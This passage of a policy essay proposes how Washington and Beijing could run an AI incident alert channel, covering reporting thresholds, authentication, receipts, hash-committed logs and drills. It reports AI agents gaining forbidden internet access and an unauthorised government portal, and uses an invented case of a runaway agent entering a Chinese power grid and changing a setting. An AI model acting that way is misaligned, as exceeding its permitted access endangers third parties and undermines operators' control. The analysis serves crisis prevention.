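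| Military AI choosing targets | Discard | Excluded, but very relevant to a clash |
| Lab that allegedly failed to report a violent user | Discard | AI did not cause the violence |
| Russian influence campaigns | Escalate | An alert would amount to an accusation |
| Propaganda planted in AI training data | Escalate | Too slow to need an urgent line |

Five of the ten cases met the criteria for escalation, but none of those five was an accident that a government might mistake for an attack. The coding agent, the case closest to a rogue action, received only the lesser alert. The criteria serve a broader purpose, so Washington and Beijing cannot simply adopt a general definition of a serious AI incident for a crisis channel.

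Rules based on proven harm would do worse. Gomez and colleagues note that SB 53 sets some of its thresholds at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, and that those in the European Union's AI Act are also mostly met only after harm occurs. The agent in the Chinese power company has hurt nobody, and neither had the OpenAI agent that, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June. A government that waited for casualties would send its alert after the other side had started planning a response.

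Loss of control is a better trigger for notification. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents had gained forbidden internet access by 26 May, 46 days before the break-in. A lab that used this trigger and monitored its agents adequately would have told Washington then. Washington would have had little reason to tell Beijing, however, because the agents had not yet touched anyone else's network. The threshold for informing one's own government should therefore be lower than for informing a rival.

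A short list of events that require an alert might work better for the channel than a scale of severity. Each government could promise to send an alert whenever an AI system outside its operator's control has entered, or may have entered, a network in the other country, or has sent commands to equipment there. Like "unexplained" in the 1971 nuclear agreement, the words "may have" would let an official report an event before understanding it.

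Gomez and colleagues also left intent out of their criteria, because investigators can rarely determine it early on. They cite the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report certain outbreaks whether they are natural or deliberate. The duty officer should likewise be able to report that the agent was in the power company's systems without first proving that nobody ordered it there.

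A low reporting threshold would catch more of the incidents that could alarm the other government, but it would also let through more harmless ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that labs notice 300 incidents a month, one of which could cause alarm. Rules that catch that one 95% of the time but also let through a fifth of the harmless ones would produce about 61 messages a month, and tired officials would stop reading them carefully. Stricter rules might let through only one harmless incident in 200 and produce about two messages a month, but they would miss the dangerous incident half the time. Putting minor cases in a weekly summary and reserving the urgent line for events on the short list would ease this tradeoff.

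### Treasury or the military?

By 3:30 the duty officer has decided to send the alert. She now needs to know where in Beijing to send it, and several offices in the two governments could run the channel.

Economic officials have been in charge so far. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. But in China, AI policy normally also involves the foreign ministry's arms control department, which handles nuclear weapons and missiles as well. AsiaOne notes that Washington has no single equivalent and divides the subject among several departments. The two defence establishments are working separately on the memorandum on military crisis communication.

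A treasury is an odd place for an emergency channel because its officials do not command ships or run air defences, but a channel that belongs to the economic relationship might survive a Taiwan crisis that shut down a military one. In August 2022, Beijing cut off military and climate talks but left trade talks alone. If Beijing treats AI as a pillar of good relations, as it reportedly did in 2024, it could cut off the AI channel as it did the climate talks. Under economic officials, the channel would also be more exposed to disputes over tariffs or chips, though losing it then would be less dangerous than losing it during a military crisis.

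The message still has to reach people who can stop a military response. A civilian desk could run the channel and be required to copy every urgent alert to the military command centre in its own capital within minutes. If the copying fails, Beijing's economic officials could have a truthful explanation of the intrusion while PLA officers, unaware of it, prepare to respond. Norway's letter about its rocket similarly reached Moscow but not the radar crews, who took the rocket for a missile. Putting the PLA in charge would get alerts to commanders faster, but a call from an American lab's regulator to a Chinese general would look like a military event.

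### Writing and authenticating the message

The alert should be in writing, for the same reasons that Washington and Moscow chose a teletype, and it should follow a fixed form. Tianjiao Jiang, the Fudan University scholar who proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, wants governments to be able to use it to say that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Each of these could have a standard code whose Chinese and English meanings the two sides agree on beforehand, so that nobody has to work out a translation during an incident.

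| Part of the message | Invented example | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Unauthorised; still under investigation | Both sides already agree on the meaning |
| Known | A US company's AI agent entered the network at 20:05 on Friday | Beijing can compare this with its own logs |
| Unknown | Whether the agent changed any settings | A later correction will look less like a lie |
| Orders | No order found so far; two agencies have yet to answer | Avoids a denial that may prove false |
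| Action taken | The company cut off the agent at 02:11 | Beijing can check whether the activity stopped |
| Next message | 07:00, even if there is no news | Silence before then has no meaning |

The row on orders will be the hardest to write. Officials will want to say that the United States had nothing to do with the incident, but at 4 a.m. they cannot know that. If it turns out that an intelligence agency had asked the lab for help with something similar, a sweeping denial will discredit every later message.

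Beijing must also be able to tell that the alert is real, which a digital signature makes possible. The American desk signs the message with a secret key, and the Chinese desk uses a matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key sent it and that nobody has altered it since. The two governments should exchange the public keys in person and keep the secret ones on equipment that never connects to the internet, because an AI agent that has been stealing passwords might otherwise find them. Requiring two people to approve each message would make a stolen key less useful and would add only a minute or two.

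A valid signature proves who sent a message but not that the message is true. The channel is more likely to fail for a mundane reason, such as an expired key or a Chinese operator who has never seen a real alert and assumes the first one is a test.

### An acknowledgement that commits nobody

Under the usual protocol for military hotlines, Beijing could take 48 hours to respond to an alert, largely because Chinese officials must wait for their leaders to decide what to say. The new channel could avoid much of this delay by requiring the Chinese desk only to confirm within, say, 15 minutes that a person had read the message, without commenting on its contents.

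During the 2016 drone seizure, the Chinese crew acknowledged American radio messages without acting on them, which is a small precedent for sending a receipt. A receipt would not require officials to discuss anything, and the leadership would have to approve the procedure only once, in peacetime.

A machine could send a receipt for an alert instantly, but this would show only that the equipment was on. A receipt from a person would be more useful, and a later one stating that the alert had reached the military command centre would be more useful still. Beijing may refuse to send this later receipt because it would reveal how information travels inside the Chinese system, and Washington might refuse too.

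Reliable receipts also create a danger, because once the Chinese desk has answered hundreds of messages within minutes, a missing receipt during a Taiwan crisis will look deliberate, even if the cause is a cable cut by a ship's anchor. The channel therefore needs at least two independent routes, perhaps a cable and a satellite link, and a rule that the sender tries both before drawing any conclusion. CATALINK, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, aims to build a global crisis communications system that keeps working when ordinary networks fail. Its design favours simple messaging equipment that every government can inspect, which would suit two governments that distrust each other's technology. Such a system would be especially useful during a widespread AI-enabled cyberattack.

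### Proving it without giving away secrets

The Chinese power company now searches its logs, and officials in Beijing ask for evidence. The most useful items are modest: the addresses of the servers the agent used, the times it was active and the accounts it took over. Beijing can check all of these itself and use them to help remove anything the agent left behind.

Even from this list, Beijing learns which weakness the agent exploited, and American intelligence might have wanted to keep that weakness for its own use. If Beijing confirms that the times match, Washington learns how well the company monitors its network. The lab will also object to sharing the agent's full records, since they may expose how its model works and how to use it to break into other companies.

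A hash commitment would let the lab keep its records private and still prove later that they had not been altered. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. At 4 a.m. Washington sends Beijing the hash of the complete log. If Washington releases the log a month later, perhaps to a few inspectors, the recipients can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has edited the log since that morning.

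This would rule out the possibility that Washington rewrote its account after learning what Beijing knew, but a government planning an attack could still prepare a false log in advance. If labs automatically sent hashes of their logs to an outside body every hour, a forger would have to start long before the operation. Even then, a real order given by telephone would not appear in the log.

### Updates and stalling

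At 7 a.m. Washington sends the promised update, which says that the agent did change one setting, on a device that controls a backup generator. This is embarrassing, and an impatient official could easily have written at 4 a.m. that the agent had changed nothing. Beijing is already prepared for bad news because the earlier message listed what was unknown on a separate line.

Suppose instead that the alert was a trick and American officers had sent the agent themselves. Each update could give them a few more hours inside the grid, so Beijing would need a rule for how long an alert should delay its response. It could agree to wait three hours at a time if the activity had stopped and each update contained at least one new fact that Beijing could check. The Americans would gain little from stalling if the agent was already off the network, and Beijing would remain free to block traffic and raise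 its defences throughout.

A government could also send a false alert to see how the other side reacts. An invented warning about a power company, for example, might reveal which systems Beijing checks first and how quickly. Asking the recipient only to confirm receipt would limit what the sender learns, as would keeping a record of alerts that proved unfounded.

That record could also help truthful senders. If 40 routine notices have all proved accurate, a standard rule of thumb (add one to the successes and two to the total) gives a 41 in 42 chance, or about 98%, that the next will be accurate. Officials should discount this estimate heavily in a crisis, because a government preparing a deception has a strong reason to be honest about small matters first.

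### Drills

For the invented alert to work, the lab had to notice the agent and report it, the officer had to judge it serious, and the message had to go out, pass authentication and receive an answer. If each of these six steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds only 53% of the time. Practice is an inexpensive way to raise each step to 98%, which would raise the total to 89%.

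Operators on the Washington–Moscow hotline sent each other test messages every hour, often passages of literature. A daily test would be enough to find a dead cable or an expired key on the AI channel, but testing whether anyone would wake the right general requires exercises in which a lab and both governments handle an invented incident from start to finish. Some should begin without warning on a holiday, since officials may be away when an incident happens. Chinese officials were out planting trees when the EP-3 collided with a fighter in 2001.

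The two governments could start with OpenAI's July timeline and ask when each desk would have sent or received a message. Gomez and colleagues used a similar method, walking through each case and then changing a detail, such as the number of countries affected, to see whether the result changed. If the Chinese desk would have sent an alert in May and the American desk in late July, they define a serious incident differently, and it is better to learn this from an exercise than during a real incident.

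### Rules, hotlines and habits

Experts with proposals for AI crises differ over where to begin. Melanie Sisson starts with prevention, through her rule that only humans may launch the most dangerous cyberattacks. If both governments followed it, an unexplained attack on a nuclear command system would be somewhat more likely to be an accident, and an alert about such an accident would be easier to believe. But each government would have to trust the other to comply, and the rule would not bind a private lab's runaway agent.

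Jiang proposes both red lines and a hotline. He would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and would add protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries do not use the same phrase for different amounts of machine autonomy. Bessent has described the Shenzhen understanding in several ways and Xi in a single broad phrase, which suggests that Jiang is right to worry. Jiang's hotline would be military, unlike the channel that Bessent negotiated.

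Sisson and Jiang took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019 and that helps inform official talks. Neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals. Of the three approaches, the Institute for Security and Technology's puts the most weight on routine. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for a habit of talking and was published just before the White House announced the channel. Routine contact is harder to announce at a summit than a red line, but it made the nuclear risk centers useful, and it would give operators the practice that a rarely used hotline cannot. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, quoted by ABC News, thought the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability more durable.

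These ideas fit together fairly well. If the governments could adopt only one this winter, the habit would probably be the best choice, because they could start it without agreeing on a definition of autonomy and it would expose the faults in whatever line they build.

### Reasons for doubt

Carla Freeman's objection to hotlines is that Beijing may not answer. This objection is weaker against an alert that requires only an acknowledgment of receipt, but it remains strong whenever the United States is the victim and Beijing has to send the first message. The published agreement does not oblige either government to send an alert, and a Chinese official who discovers a runaway AI agent will need permission to disclose it.

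That official also has political reasons to keep quiet. Beijing has long argued that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. In the interview in which he described the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent also called Chinese models "dangerous", said they were being used in cyberattacks, and argued that the best defence was for American labs to keep their lead. The US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on chips that same week. A Chinese lab that reported an escaped agent might reasonably expect the US to cite its report when next arguing for export controls. The two governments could promise not to use alerts in this way, but an American president cannot make that promise for Congress.

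Each side has also treated warnings about AI as a trick. In September, Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a conspiracy to help China, while Chinese state-backed media accused an American AI executive of spreading the same fears to help the United States. The language cooled before the summit, but the channel still depends on officials in both capitals believing bad news about AI from people they recently accused of inventing it. *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, welcomes more talks with Washington but insists that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

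Incidents caused by the governments' own AI agents are the hardest to fit into any of these designs. If an American private lab's agent breaks into a Chinese power company, Washington can report it with some embarrassment. If the agent belonged to the NSA and went further than its operators intended, Washington could not report it honestly without admitting to espionage and revealing a secret program. Beijing would face the same problem with a PLA agent. Neither government is likely to send such an alert, and the other knows this, so it will always suspect that an alert blaming a private company is covering for an intelligence agency.
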